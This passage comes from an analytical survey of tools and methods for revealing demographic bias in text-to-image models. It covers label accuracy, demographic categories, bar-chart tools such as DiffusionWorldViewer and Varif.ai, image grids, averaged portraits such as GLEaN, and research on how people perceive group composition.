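A classifier's accuracy on one set of pictures may not hold for another. CLIP's average accuracy for gender was 98.7% on the celebrity photographs Teo and colleagues used, but 87.2% on Luo and colleagues' generated pictures. Accuracy can also vary within a group. Balestri cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru in which commercial classifiers got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong more than 30% of the time. If one prompt produces mostly light-skinned women and another mostly dark-skinned women, a single accuracy figure for women will be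 wrong for at least one of the prompts.

The best remedy is to hand-label some of the tool's own outputs, but this takes a fair amount of work. Even if the labeller gets 48 of 50 women right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on women runs from about 87% to 99%. The correction also magnifies chance variation. If the labeller is right 70% of the time for each group, the formula divides by 0.4, which makes the margin of error two and a half times as wide. For an attribute with more than two values, the user needs to know how often the labeller mistakes each value for each of the others.

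### The dispute over demographic categories

All these calculations assume that each picture has a correct label. *Stereotype-Free Classification of Fictitious Faces* (2020) argues that computer-made faces have no correct label for gender or race, because they belong to no real person. According to the *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), nobody can infer race or ethnicity from any image.

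Another objection is that fixed categories leave some people out. Luo and colleagues used two sexes because they had no reliable way to recognise non-binary people by appearance. They left out Hispanic and Latino people because that group varies widely in appearance. Both reasons are sensible, but a chart with these categories will show no non-binary or Latino people, whatever the image model draws. Balestri's classifier had a Latino category and put 42 of Gemini's 1,600 pictures in it.

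*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) accepts much of this criticism but defends some counting. Dong and Wang argue that predicting gender is always illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's freedom to determine their own gender. They also argue that predicted labels can give valid overall measurements of discrimination against women, but not against transgender and non-binary people. They would allow these labels only when no other reasonable method brings the same benefit.

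This seems right for charts of generated pictures. Stereotypes work through what viewers see, and viewers will see a man in a picture of a doctor whether or not the face has a true gender. There is also no real person to misgender. The objection to fixed categories is harder to answer, and researchers have tried several approaches.

The simplest approach is to describe only appearance. The survey does this with the terms "gender presentation" and "skintone", and a chart could say "appears to be a woman". But people interpret appearance differently. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) calls labels based on visual cues inherently subjective because of cultural differences and personal interpretation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) had two people label 648 web pictures and compared their labels with a classifier's. For race, the disagreements between the two people followed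 much the same patterns as those between people and the classifier.

An "unclear" category, as in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, keeps ambiguous pictures on the chart. It doesn't reliably represent non-binary people, though, because a non-binary person may look unambiguously like a man or a woman.

Tools can also let users define the categories. CLIP and multimodal language models accept any description of a category, and Vipera's users can add categories and correct wrong labels. But nobody knows how accurate the labeller is for a category that a user has just made up, so the correction formula can't be used.

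Clustering avoids preset categories by grouping pictures that look alike. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) uses it because invented people have no inherent gender or ethnicity. The software in *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) generates its own criteria for sorting the pictures. When it sorted pictures of occupations, its largest group matched the direction of bias identified by people in 72.3% of cases. But Dong and Wang point out that using a cluster, or a feature such as hair length, as a substitute for gender is itself a gender prediction. A viewer who sees a cluster of long-haired faces and thinks "women" is using a gender category again, with no measure of how often it is wrong.

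For non-experts, the most defensible choice is probably to label appearance, include an "unclear" bar, and let users open the pictures behind each bar. Users can then see which pictures the labeller counted as showing a woman, and can disagree.

### Labelling text

The simplest way to label text is with a word list. A program might label a doctor's biography as being about a woman if it contains "she", "her" or "woman". Anyone can check the list, but "she" may refer to a patient, and a text with none of the words gets no label.

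Luccioni and colleagues used this method on computer-written descriptions of generated pictures. Gender-marked words appeared in 97.66% of full captions but in only 45.56% of short answers to "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Among descriptions with such a word, the share of women was about 30% for both types. The match is reassuring, but the figure for short answers excludes more than half of them.

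A language model can work out whom a pronoun refers to and answer questions that no word list covers. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* used GPT-4o-mini to check 500 captions from each model for five kinds of language error. GPT-4o-mini had to give five yes-or-no answers in a fixed order, which made them easy to count. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the labels repeatable, but repeatable labels can still be wrong. The same method would work for classifying the main character as a woman, a man or of unclear gender.

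Texts can be clustered too. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) converted 9,102 statements of stereotypes into vectors, grouped those that were close together, and had GPT-4 name each group from its typical words and examples. The 15 groups covered 57% of the statements. A bar chart would have to show the ungrouped 43% as "other", which would probably be the longest bar.

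## Bar charts of who appears, with controls to change the mix

The most direct way to display the labels is a bar chart beside the pictures, with one bar for each category and the bar's length showing that category's share. If the bar for men is nine times as long as the bar for women, a user can see the difference without counting faces. Some papers call this display a histogram.

A bar showing a percentage looks the same whether it is based on 10 pictures or 1,000. Hugging Face's *New AI bias detection tool for artificial images*, a post on a site where people share AI models, describes a tool for journalists that makes 10 pictures per prompt. The tool plots skin colours and shows gender as a grid, with light green for men and dark green for women. If each cell stands for one picture, readers can see how few there are. The post reports no women doctors in India, Canada or France across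 multiple prompts. Even if none of the ten pictures for a prompt show a woman, the model might produce a sizeable share of women over many more pictures, but the same result from several prompts is stronger evidence.

### Balanced charts can hide a skewed combination

A chart of one attribute can't show how it combines with another. Suppose two models each generate 100 pictures of a doctor, and a tool charts apparent gender and apparent age separately.

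| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 25 | 50 |
| Women 40 or over | 25 | 0 |
| Men under 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Men 40 or over | 25 | 50 |
| Gender chart (women / men) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Age chart (under 40 / 40 or over) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

Both models produce the same two balanced-looking charts, even though all of Model B's women are young and all of its men are older. A viewer might therefore take the women for junior staff and the men for their superiors. With these totals, the number of young women could be anything from 0 to 50 without changing either chart.

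Real models also depict women and men differently. *Strike a POSE* (2026) measured these differences by occupation, including the gap in average age, in models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. One prompt-rewriting method left both of the study's measures of depiction bias at 80% or more of their original values.

A tool can show the combination by splitting the bar for women by age, or by letting the user click that bar so that the age chart counts only women. This works for two attributes at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. The FairFace classifier's gender, race and age groups make 126 combinations, so 400 pictures would average only about three per combination.

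### DiffusionWorldViewer

De Simone and colleagues built DiffusionWorldViewer after informal discussions with researchers and users of image models. They concluded that users often attribute a biased picture to a one-off mistake. The user types any prompt, and the tool shows five pictures from Stable Diffusion under three stacked bar charts for gender, race and age. With five pictures, a single wrong label moves a bar by 20 percentage points.

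These charts and pictures fill the left half of the screen. The right half has matching charts for the mix that the user wants, with the edited pictures below them. The user can set this mix in four ways:

- Parity gives every FairFace group an equal share.
- US demographics uses census figures.
- Absolute editing lets the user tick the groups that should appear.
- Relative editing has a slider that moves the model's own mix towards parity. If 20% of the pictures show women, halfway is 35%.

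The slider stops at parity because De Simone and colleagues wanted to make harmful edits harder. Absolute editing has no such limit, so a user could still ask for only one group.

For each picture, the program then randomly draws one gender, one race and one age band, weighted by the chosen shares. This gives three keywords, such as "female person", "black person" and an age range. The program applies them through semantic guidance, a method that Brack and colleagues published in 2023. At each refinement step, an image model predicts which noise to remove. Semantic guidance makes an extra prediction for each keyword, subtracts the prediction made without text, and adds the difference to the step, mainly where it is largest. This changes the person but often keeps the pose and background close to the original. De Simone and colleagues chose this method over rewording the prompt because it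 better preserves the composition.

Rolling dice for each picture can give a small set a mix far from the chosen shares. If women and men have equal shares, five pictures split three to two only 62.5% of the time, and one set in 16 shows a single gender. A group with a 6% share will be missing from 73% of sets. Six participants in the user study said that parity or US demographics didn't produce the mix they expected. One suggested assigning fixed numbers instead of rolling dice, which would be better for a set of five.

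Parity also produces odd results for age. Three of the nine age bands are below 20, so under parity a third of surgeons would be children or teenagers. In a case study based on one participant's work, the prompt was for a young child doing a science experiment, and applying parity changed one of the children into an older woman.

The study consisted of 45- to 60-minute interviews with 18 people. Twelve were students, nine worked or studied in machine learning, and only one had never used an image model, so this was not a test with non-experts. Participants first tried two or three prompts in the left half of the tool, saying what they expected before each set of images appeared. They then chose an edit and commented on the result.

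Eleven of them found that the pictures didn't match the places they knew. A man who grew up in Kenya asked for a Maasai warrior herding cattle in Nairobi, expecting a skyline, but got a savanna. None of the three charts covers the setting, so he could only have noticed this in the pictures. The other seven found the model's pictures close to their own experience. One, an illustrator from Poland, then began to wonder how the model would show other people, and realised that she mostly drew people who looked like her.

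Participants found it hard to choose a mix, and their choices changed with the prompt. Five chose US demographics and five chose absolute editing. Four couldn't decide between parity and US demographics because they weren't sure whether to show an ideal world or the real one.

Many participants noticed that the race labels were wrong and relied on their own judgment. One participant, who described himself as face-blind, relied on the labels more than the others did, although he was probably the least able to catch their mistakes. Several participants also saw that editing made the people look worse, and some edits had little effect. When one participant applied parity to "a photo of a surgeon", the new pictures looked much like the old ones.

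### Varif.ai

DiffusionWorldViewer's users also wanted to edit body type, clothing, wealth, emotions and background. One warned that such a list could go on forever. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed list by letting users name the attributes themselves.

They began with an elicitation study, asking people what they needed before designing the tool. Eight participants, most with design or art experience, each spent 30 minutes describing how they look for reference pictures and trying a basic generator that showed ten pictures at a time. Five mentioned variety in style, five in colour and three in background. Six judged a set diverse if it covered a wide range of labels. Some wanted unequal proportions, such as mostly centred compositions with a few exceptions. Their topics included dancing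 frogs and a falling monkey. One participant wanted "people" to include all ethnicities, but the reported answers are mainly about creative variety, so the tool came from a need for varied pictures more than a need to detect bias.

Varif.ai works in a loop of three steps:

1. **Generate.** The user enters a prompt and a number of pictures, and the image model SDXL Lightning produces them. Ten pictures take about six seconds on a powerful graphics processor.
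2. **Verify.** The user types an attribute, such as "age", and the language model LLaMA-2 proposes labels that fit the prompt. For a doctor these run from "30s" to "70s", and for a bridge from "newly built" to "historic". The user can change them. CLIP gives each picture the label that matches it best, and a histogram shows the counts. Pointing at a bar highlights its pictures, so a user could point at "women" and see whether they are all young.
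3. **Vary.** Each bar has a slider, and a "Balance" button makes all the bars equal. The user then generates a new set with the chosen mix and can repeat the loop or return to an earlier set.

The sliders work through what Michelessa and colleagues call probabilistic prompts. If the user sets a car's colour to 40% red, 50% green and 10% blue, the program picks a colour at random with those probabilities for each picture and adds it to the prompt. This doesn't require access to the image model's internals, so it would also work with a commercial service. But blue will be missing from about 35% of ten-picture sets. The system by Nizam and Davis, which also rewrites prompts, uses equal shares instead if the user doesn't want outside statistics.

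Varif.ai draws each attribute separately, so the probability of a combination is the product of its parts:

p(woman, under 40) = p(woman) × p(under 40)

If gender and age are both set to 50%, a quarter of the prompts will specify a young woman and a quarter an older one, as in Model A above. Setting both attributes would therefore correct Model B if the pictures matched the prompts. Setting gender alone would not be enough, because the prompts would leave age open and the model could keep drawing young women. Users also cannot request a combination of attributes. One user wanted community centres that were crowded by day and empty at night, but the tool could not link the two attributes.

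The same eight people tried the finished tool for another 30 minutes. Six added attributes one at a time to see what each did. A textile designer who wanted colourful frogs saw too many green ones, balanced the colours, and then cut green further. The histogram still showed most frogs as green when they no longer looked green to her. She suspected the grass was causing the labelling errors.

Michelessa and colleagues later checked for this kind of error by hand-labelling 20 pictures for each of 12 attributes. Where CLIP was less accurate, the histograms showed a less even mix, but the pictures themselves were not significantly less even. A user who trusts the histogram may therefore keep correcting a set that is already balanced.

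The controlled evaluation had 20 new participants, aged 21 to 33. Nine had never used an image generator and the rest had done so only a few times, so they were closer to non-experts than the people in De Simone and colleagues' study. Each participant generated images of doctors, birds or cars. They first worked towards an open-ended goal, such as finding inspiration for a children's book with doctors in it, using both Varif.ai and a version that had only a prompt box. The researchers varied which version came first to limit order effects. Participants then used Varif.ai for two more specific tasks, one that listed attributes to diversify and one that gave exact shares, such as 75% women and 25% men.

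The main measure was the span of each picture set. A version of CLIP turns each picture into a vector z, and z̄ is the average of those vectors:

span = 95th percentile of |z − z̄|

A higher span means that the pictures are more spread out.

| Pictures | Average span |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, no user changes | 0.35 |
| Prompt box only, open-ended goal | 0.45 |
| Varif.ai, open-ended goal | 0.65 |
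| Varif.ai, attributes given | 0.80 |
| Varif.ai, exact shares given | 0.71 |

The difference between Varif.ai and the prompt box is large and statistically significant, so the tool does help people make more varied sets. But span doesn't measure social bias. A set of male doctors in 20 different settings could have a higher span than a gender-balanced set in one clinic. The exact shares produced a lower span than the list of attributes, which makes sense because a precise target may not be varied.

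Participants also spent longer with Varif.ai (10.2 minutes, compared with 6.3), which Michelessa and colleagues interpret as engagement. The difference was not significant by the study's own threshold, and people may need more time to operate a tool with more controls. Participants given exact targets came closer to them than in the earlier tasks, scoring 0.79, compared with 0.74 and 0.73, on a measure of how well two distributions match. That gain is modest, given that they hadn't seen the targets in the earlier tasks.

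When GPT-4o and a program called Promptist wrote varied prompts, the pictures had a higher span than those of most Varif.ai users. Varif.ai was better at producing equal shares for the attributes users chose most often, especially for doctors. However, the automatic methods had received only a general request for diverse prompts, with no list of attributes.

### Try Before You Bias

Vice and colleagues wanted to measure bias without choosing attributes beforehand. Their method counts the words in computer-written captions and is available as *Try Before You Bias (TBYB)*, a web application on Hugging Face. The user enters the identifier of a public model there, such as "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5", and picks one of two tests. The general test uses built-in lists of objects and occupations. The task-oriented test takes one word, such as "burger" or "women", and searches COCO, a collection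 of captioned photographs, for 50 captions containing it. By default, the application generates two pictures per prompt, according to its code on Hugging Face.

The application reports three scores. Distribution bias, B_D, describes how evenly the caption words are spread. The program sorts the M different words from most to least frequent and rescales each count n_i to lie between 0 and 1:

ñ_i = (n_i − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

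It then adds up the area under the resulting curve:

B_D = Σ (ñ_i + ñ_(i+1)) / 2, for i from 1 to M − 1

If four words appear 101, 11, 6 and 1 times, the rescaled counts are 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, and B_D is 0.65. If the counts are instead 101, 81, 61 and 1, B_D is 1.9. The more even set has the higher score, so a high "distribution bias" means less bias. The score also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so swapping the counts for "man" and "woman" would leave it unchanged.

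Jaccard hallucination, H_J, compares the objects in the prompt, X, with the objects in the picture's caption, Y. For each picture it is

1 − (number of objects in both X and Y) / (number of objects in either)

and the program averages this over all the pictures. If the prompt mentions an apple and a table and the caption adds a cup, two of three objects match and the score is 1/3. An omitted object raises the score too. But almost any picture has to contain things that the prompt left out, so a high score may just mean a detailed caption.

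The generative miss rate, M_G, is the average rate at which CLIP classifies a picture as not showing the subject of its prompt. It can reveal that a model generates burgers when prompted for cars, but not that it generates only male doctors, because every picture still shows a doctor.

Vice and colleagues tested the scores by training models to favour McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. With prompts about burgers, coffee and drinks, all three scores moved in the expected direction for all four models. The general test was less successful. DeepFloyd-IF's B_D rose from 6.7 to 14.9 in its most heavily altered version, making that version the least biased of all 12 on this score. It also had a miss rate of 51%, so many of its pictures had little to do with their prompts.

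Even experts can misread these numbers. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the same team writes that an average hallucination score of about 0.55 implies a 55% overlap between the objects in the prompt and the picture. By the team's own formula, the overlap is 45%. That study also combines the three scores into one:

B_log = −(ln B_D + ln(1 − H_J) + ln(1 − M_G))

Most scores are negative, and scores closer to zero mean more bias, so Stable Diffusion XL (−1.45) counts as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (−1.94). The study used 300 pictures of random objects per model, so its finding that newer general-purpose models score as less biased doesn't show that they depict women and men more equally.

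The comparison charts would probably confuse a non-expert further. They label each bar with a long evaluation code instead of the model's name. The source code on Hugging Face also includes a "Normalize" switch that reverses the distribution bias score, so a tall bar means more bias instead of less, but the chart's title stays the same. Normalising also makes the scores depend on which evaluations the user has selected. If the user selects only two, the one with the lower raw B_D gets 1 and the other gets 0, even if their raw scores are almost identical.

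The curves in Vice and colleagues' paper are a little easier to understand. They plot how often each word appears, from the most frequent to the least, and a steep drop means that a few words dominate. But the horizontal axis shows only each word's rank, so readers can't tell which words those are. The most useful output for a non-expert is probably the list of words and counts, which the application offers as a spreadsheet file, because it makes it easy to see, for example, that "man" appeared more often than "woman". These judgements about readability are based only on the design, since Vice and colleagues tested their scores on models and datasets, not on readers.

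### Noticing the bias or repairing the pictures

DiffusionWorldViewer and Varif.ai change the outputs a user gets but not the model, so anyone who enters the same prompt without these tools will still get the original mix. Users may still learn something about the model, but this depends on what they see before they start editing.

DiffusionWorldViewer shows its three charts whether or not the user suspects anything, and keeps them next to the edited version. Varif.ai draws a histogram only after the user chooses an attribute. In Michelessa and colleagues' example, the user sees from the pictures that most of the doctors are old white men and then adds "ethnicity", so the chart measures a skew the user has already noticed. A "Suggest" button can propose attributes, but in the small study, participants who lacked ideas didn't use it.

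Once the user generates a new set with the sliders, the prompts are no longer neutral, so the histogram no longer measures the model's bias. Someone who presses "Balance" straight away will see equal bars and may think the model is fair. Keeping the original chart on screen would reduce this risk.

The design of the controls can also influence what people see as normal. *GANSlider* (2022) found that preview pictures on sliders changed how people used them, and therefore which outputs they saw. It also cites evidence that people take the middle of a slider to be the typical value. A one-click button for equal shares may similarly make parity look like the correct answer when it is only one possible reference.

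Some of De Simone and colleagues' participants said that the controls made them think about representation. One argued that leaving the mix alone should be a conscious decision, because "a non-choice is a choice". But the interviewers had asked participants to compare how the model depicts the world with their own view of it, and later asked whether the tool had changed their thinking. Both questions make such answers more likely. The man from Kenya called the tool a game changer mainly because he could finally make pictures that looked like him and his friends. This is a real benefit, but it is limited to fixing his own pictures.

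Edits that fail may teach users more than edits that work. The participant whose images of surgeons hardly changed suggested that the model had little variety to draw on for that word. Users don't get that hint from an edit that works perfectly, and such an edit can also hide a problem outside the images. Another participant worried that brands would generate diverse-looking advertisements without hiring a more diverse workforce.

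An experiment could separate noticing bias from repairing it by giving one group only the charts and another group both the charts and the editing controls. Both groups would then predict the model's mix for a new prompt without using the tool. If the group with controls predicted better, editing would have taught them something about the model. Neither study included such a test.

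## Image grids and averaged portraits

A tool can also show users a grid of the generated images. A grid doesn't require labelling the people in them, which avoids classification errors, and it keeps the clothes and backgrounds that a gender chart leaves out. But the viewer has to sort and count the images by eye. An averaged portrait merges many generated faces into one, which saves the viewer that work but discards most of what the grid contains.

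### The Stable Diffusion Bias Explorer and Stable Bias

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, released the Stable Diffusion Bias Explorer in late October 2022. According to PetaPixel's *New Tool Allows Users to See Bias in AI Image Generators*, the user picks one of about 150 professions and adds a descriptive word from a short list. Half the words are coded as masculine, such as "assertive", and half as feminine, such as "gentle". For "ambitious CEO" the tool showed men in black and blue suits, and for "supportive CEO" it showed equal numbers of women and men. One user found that it showed only men as self-confident cooks and only women as compassionate cooks.

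Viewers can tell at a glance when one grid shows only men and the other only women. They could easily miss a smaller difference, such as three women in nine pictures versus five in nine, and a difference that small might be due to chance.

*Stable Bias*, the 2023 project by Luccioni and colleagues, extended the idea to three systems (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2) and 146 professions. Its Diffusion Bias Explorer lets users compare different systems' grids for the same profession. The team used it throughout the project to check their measurements by eye, and it gave them an early sign of how alike the generated CEOs looked. Another tool finds images with colours or visual structure similar to those of a chosen picture. With it, the team found clothing patterns that a face classifier would not have counted, including many stereotypical Native American headdresses, as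 well as firefighters in red and nurses in blue scrubs.

The project also sorted pictures into identity clusters, which group similar-looking people without assigning them a gender or ethnicity. Luccioni and colleagues first generated 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts, which combined 17 options for ethnicity with four for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person"). A multimodal model turned each picture into a vector, and a clustering program divided the vectors into 24 groups. A viewer can get a sense of each cluster from the most common words in its prompts. The team then assigned every profession picture to a cluster.

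The largest cluster contained 40.1% of the profession pictures. Its original pictures came mainly from prompts with "White" or "Caucasian" and either "man" or no gender. Another cluster was associated with the words "woman" and "Black", and it contained none of DALL-E 2's 210 pictures of laboratory technicians. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below about 1.4%. Luccioni and colleagues show example pictures from several clusters so that readers can check whether the grouping makes sense.

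The average face tool aligns the faces for a profession and blends them, without classifying anyone. Its developers treated a blurry result as a sign that the faces varied. Blur is only a rough guide, though, because differences in pose or hairstyle can also cause it.

### Bloomberg's investigation

Journalists brought this kind of evidence to a wider public. In Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), the Bloomberg reporters Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti describe generating more than 5,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion. They used plain prompts for seven high-paying jobs, seven low-paying jobs and words related to crime. Lighter-skinned men dominated the pictures of high-paying jobs. Women and darker-skinned people appeared more often in the pictures of low-paying jobs, and the crime-related words also produced darker-skinned people. Women made up about 3% of the judges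 pictured, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. Bass points out that this comparison is imperfect because the model learned from pictures from around the world.

Users could usually see a gap this large in a small grid. If women make up 3% of a model's images of judges, a grid of ten will contain no women about 74% of the time. If they make up 34%, that would happen less than 2% of the time. But a grid of ten isn't enough to reliably distinguish a model that shows 3% women from one that shows 10%.

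The news site Rest of World similarly investigated national stereotypes, using five generic prompts in the image generator Midjourney. The investigation, *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, won an Online Journalism Award for topical reporting.

### How well people judge a crowd of faces

Image grids depend on people's ability to form an impression of a group without studying each member, which psychologists call ensemble perception. In *Ensemble Coding and Perceptions of Belonging*, Goodale (2018) found that viewers accurately perceived a group's ratio of men to women after half a second. Alt and colleagues found the same in a 2017 study summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Their participants also judged groups with a higher share of men as more threatening.

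Viewers can also estimate the average face of a crowd. In *Gender differences in crowd perception* (Bai, Leib and colleagues, 2015), participants looked at a set of similar faces and then scrolled through a series of blended faces to find the one that best represented the set. Women were generally more accurate than men.

Khaw, Kranton and Huettel (2021), in *Oversampling of minority categories drives misperceptions of group compositions*, found that people estimating a group's make-up consistently overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Eye-tracking linked this error to people spending a disproportionate part of a brief glance on the less common gender.

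For *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues showed American participants a grid of 100 student faces, 25 of them African American. On average, participants estimated that more than 40% were African American. Both White and African American participants overestimated the share. The paper also reports that overestimating minorities reduced support for policies that promote diversity.

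Researchers disagree about why people overestimate the share of minority faces. One explanation is that people who are unsure move their answers towards what they expected. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that this can't fully explain it. When 45% of the faces were Black, participants' average estimate was above 50%, but people who expected a minority should have guessed below 50%. They think that minority faces also attract attention and are easier to remember. They also cite an experiment in which people overestimated a 25% share of Black faces more than a 25% share of white faces.

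Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, had already challenged that last result. They repeated the experiment on white and black backgrounds and found that the difference between Black and white faces depended on the background. Dark and light grey discs produced the same pattern. So the background colour of a web page could affect users' estimates of how many dark-skinned people a grid contains.

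None of these studies tested pictures from a generative model. Some also showed faces only briefly, while the user of a tool can take time to count. If the error carries over to generated images, grids will make skewed models look more balanced than they are. A count beside the grid would help, although it would again require a labeller.

### How GLEaN makes a portrait

With GLEaN, Ding and colleagues wanted to show a model's tendencies to people who may not read charts easily. The program makes one portrait for each of 40 prompts to Stable Diffusion XL:

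1. **Generate.** The model produces a large batch of pictures for each prompt. Ding, in *The Latent Gaze*, an online exhibit of the results, puts the number at thousands per label.
2. **Find the face.** A face-tracking program marks 468 points on each face. GLEaN uses them to locate the centre of each eye and the tip of the nose, and discards pictures in which the program finds no face.
3. **Reject turned and tilted heads.** GLEaN discards a picture if the nose is off-centre by more than 4% of the picture's width, or if the distance from the nose to the nearer eye is less than 65% of the distance to the farther one. The eyes must also be at least three times as far apart horizontally as vertically, which allows a tilt of about 18 degrees.
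4. **Align.** The program rotates each picture until the eyes are level, resizes it until they are 120 pixels apart, and moves it so that the left eye is always at the same point on a square canvas.
5. **Take the median.** For each pixel, the program lists the values from all the pictures in order and keeps the middle one. It does this separately for red, green and blue.

Ding and colleagues chose the median over the mean because the median is less affected by unusual pictures and produces a sharper portrait. GLEaN needs only a model's outputs, so it would also work on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

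### What the portraits showed

A face-analysis program classified 34 of the 40 portraits as men. The six it classified as women were the nurse, the pharmacist, the receptionist, the social worker, the orphan and the "elite". Ding and colleagues sorted the prompts into five social groups. The table summarises the values they published for each portrait. Skin tone is on the ten-point Monk scale, where higher numbers mean darker skin. The anger score is the program's estimate of how likely the face is to be angry.

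| Group | Portraits | Classified as women | Average skin tone | Average anger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar, such as "a lawyer" | 17 | 4 | 5.9 | 6.4% |
| Blue-collar, such as "a janitor" | 6 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| Benevolent, such as "a volunteer" | 5 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.4% |
| Marginalised, such as "a refugee" | 6 | 1 | 7.8 | 31.3% |
| Criminal, such as "a felon" | 6 | 0 | 8.2 | 61.1% |

Every criminal portrait scored 8 or 9 out of 10 for skin tone, and no white-collar portrait scored above 7. The five groups account for 59% of the variation in skin tone. The absolute scores are less trustworthy than the differences between groups, since even the lightest portraits scored 5, which may partly reflect shadows in the pictures.

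Darker portraits also had higher anger scores, a statistically significant correlation. The criminal prompts could account for much of it, because they produced faces that were both darker and angrier, so the correlation doesn't show that the model makes dark-skinned people look angry whatever the prompt. The street vendor's portrait was as dark as the prisoner's, at 8, but its anger score was 0.1%, compared with 90.6%. A better test would keep the role the same and vary only the skin tone in the prompt.

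The emotion scores, such as the farmer composite's rating of 100% sad, may also be unreliable. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their face-analysis tools may be biased, and a program trained on ordinary faces may misread a composite.

Ding and colleagues conclude that men are the model's default, but an averaged portrait can look male whether men make up a small majority of the pictures or nearly all of them. Luo and colleagues tested eight image models and found that most, including Stable Diffusion XL, were fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. The two studies used different prompts, so both results may be right.

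### What averaging loses

Suppose a model draws only two faces, one light and one dark, and both are perfectly aligned. At one point on the cheek, the light face has a brightness of 200 and the dark face has a brightness of 80. The table shows how the average brightness at that point changes with the mix of the two faces.

| Share of light faces | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 80 | 134 |
| 55% | 200 | 146 |
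| 95% | 200 | 194 |

The same thing happens at all the other pixels, so a 55% majority and a 95% majority give the same median portrait, while a shift from 45% to 55% replaces one face with the other. The mean changes with the mix, but viewers can't recover the mix from it, because a brightness of 146 could come from a 55% majority of light faces or from a hundred identical faces of medium brightness.

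Real faces vary within each type, so the effect is less extreme. With a 55% majority of light faces, the median would fall among the darker of them, and the portrait would look a little darker than with a 95% majority. A viewer who sees only one portrait can't tell from it how large the majority is.

Comparing the portraits from two prompts might not reveal a difference either. If women made up 1% of the pictures for one prompt and 35% for the other, both prompts would probably produce a man's portrait.

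A median portrait can show a combination of features that appears in none of the pictures. Suppose a third of the men have a beard and glasses, a third have a beard and a hat, and a third have glasses and a hat. Each feature appears in two-thirds of the pictures, so the portrait has all three.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions can produce similar portraits. They also warn that the face filter may remove some groups more often than others if the model draws their faces badly. This could change who appears in the portrait. For example, a model might produce 60 pictures of light-skinned people and 40 of dark-skinned people. If the filter keeps half of the first group and 90% of the second, 30 light-skinned faces and 36 dark-skinned faces remain, and the portrait will show a dark-skinned person. Publishing the number of rejected pictures, with a few examples, would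 help readers spot this.

Settings, objects and body positions mostly disappear as well. GLEaN aligns only the faces, so a stethoscope or a prison cell ends up in a different place in each picture and the median removes it. Biases like the headdresses that Luccioni and colleagues found could vanish completely. A grid of randomly chosen originals beside the portrait would restore some of this information and show how much the faces vary.

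### The risk of spreading stereotypes

A portrait captioned "a felon" could easily be mistaken for evidence about felons. Composite portraits have been misread this way before. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, made composites of successful families and of criminals. According to *Critical Topics*, Cybernetic Forests' class on AI images, he believed that people who looked alike were alike, and that the shape of a criminal's face revealed an inborn nature. GLEaN's portraits describe a model's output, not real people, but someone who sees one without an explanation may not realise this.

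Ding and colleagues acknowledge that portraits shared without context could reaffirm the stereotypes they are meant to expose, and that viewers may notice mainly what fits their existing beliefs about AI or the groups shown. Others could also use the program to search for prompts that reliably produce harmful pictures. The researchers say these risks are partly reduced because the exhibit provides context and the public code allows independent scrutiny.

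Several courses at Duke University use the exhibit to teach students about bias in AI. It tells visitors "This isn't a real person", names the model, and explains how the median works before inviting them to explore the faces. But a shared screenshot of one face leaves out this explanation. Writing "What Stable Diffusion XL drew for 'a felon'" inside the picture would be a more robust safeguard. Publishing the code does little to prevent misunderstandings and makes the program easier to misuse.

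It isn't clear how serious the risk is. Ding and colleagues' experiment measured 291 people's views of AI and of the model's bias, but not whether the portraits changed their views of immigrants or Black people.

### Portraits of a classifier's mistakes

Owens, Freiburger and colleagues (2024) used averaged faces in *Face the Facts* to study programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They ran four programs on photographs of 1,492 real people who had stated their own gender and race, so they could tell when a program was wrong. For each gender and race, they separated the correct results from the incorrect ones and averaged the faces in each group.

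These portraits can suggest why a classifier fails. In the averages, Black women whom the programs labelled as men appeared to have darker skin than those labelled correctly. Face shape and facial hair also seemed to differ. Owens and colleagues describe these comparisons as qualitative because they judged the portraits by eye.

The portraits don't show how often the classifier fails. One of the programs, Kairos, correctly labelled 164 Black women and mislabelled 16, an error rate of about 9%. It correctly labelled 145 Black men and mislabelled six, or 4%. Each of these four groups becomes one portrait of the same size, so the average of six men looks as well supported as the average of 164 women, even though each of the six contributes a sixth of the result.

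Owens and colleagues then tested whether these portraits conveyed bias to the public. Participants saw the Kairos results once as a table of the four counts and once as four portraits, in random order. The researchers told them the two displays described different companies' programs. Participants rated each program from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased).

| Participants | Rating with counts | Rating with portraits | Statistically significant? |
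|---|---|---|---|
| 228 people, mostly white | 4.04 | 3.87 | No |
| 223 Black people | 4.09 | 3.61 | Yes |

The Black participants also found the program less acceptable for airport security, identity checks and targeted advertising when they saw the portraits. In the first experiment, this was true only for advertising. Owens and colleagues suggest that Black participants may be better at noticing subtle differences between Black faces, or more alert to a harm that affects them. Another possibility is that the two samples differed in some other way.

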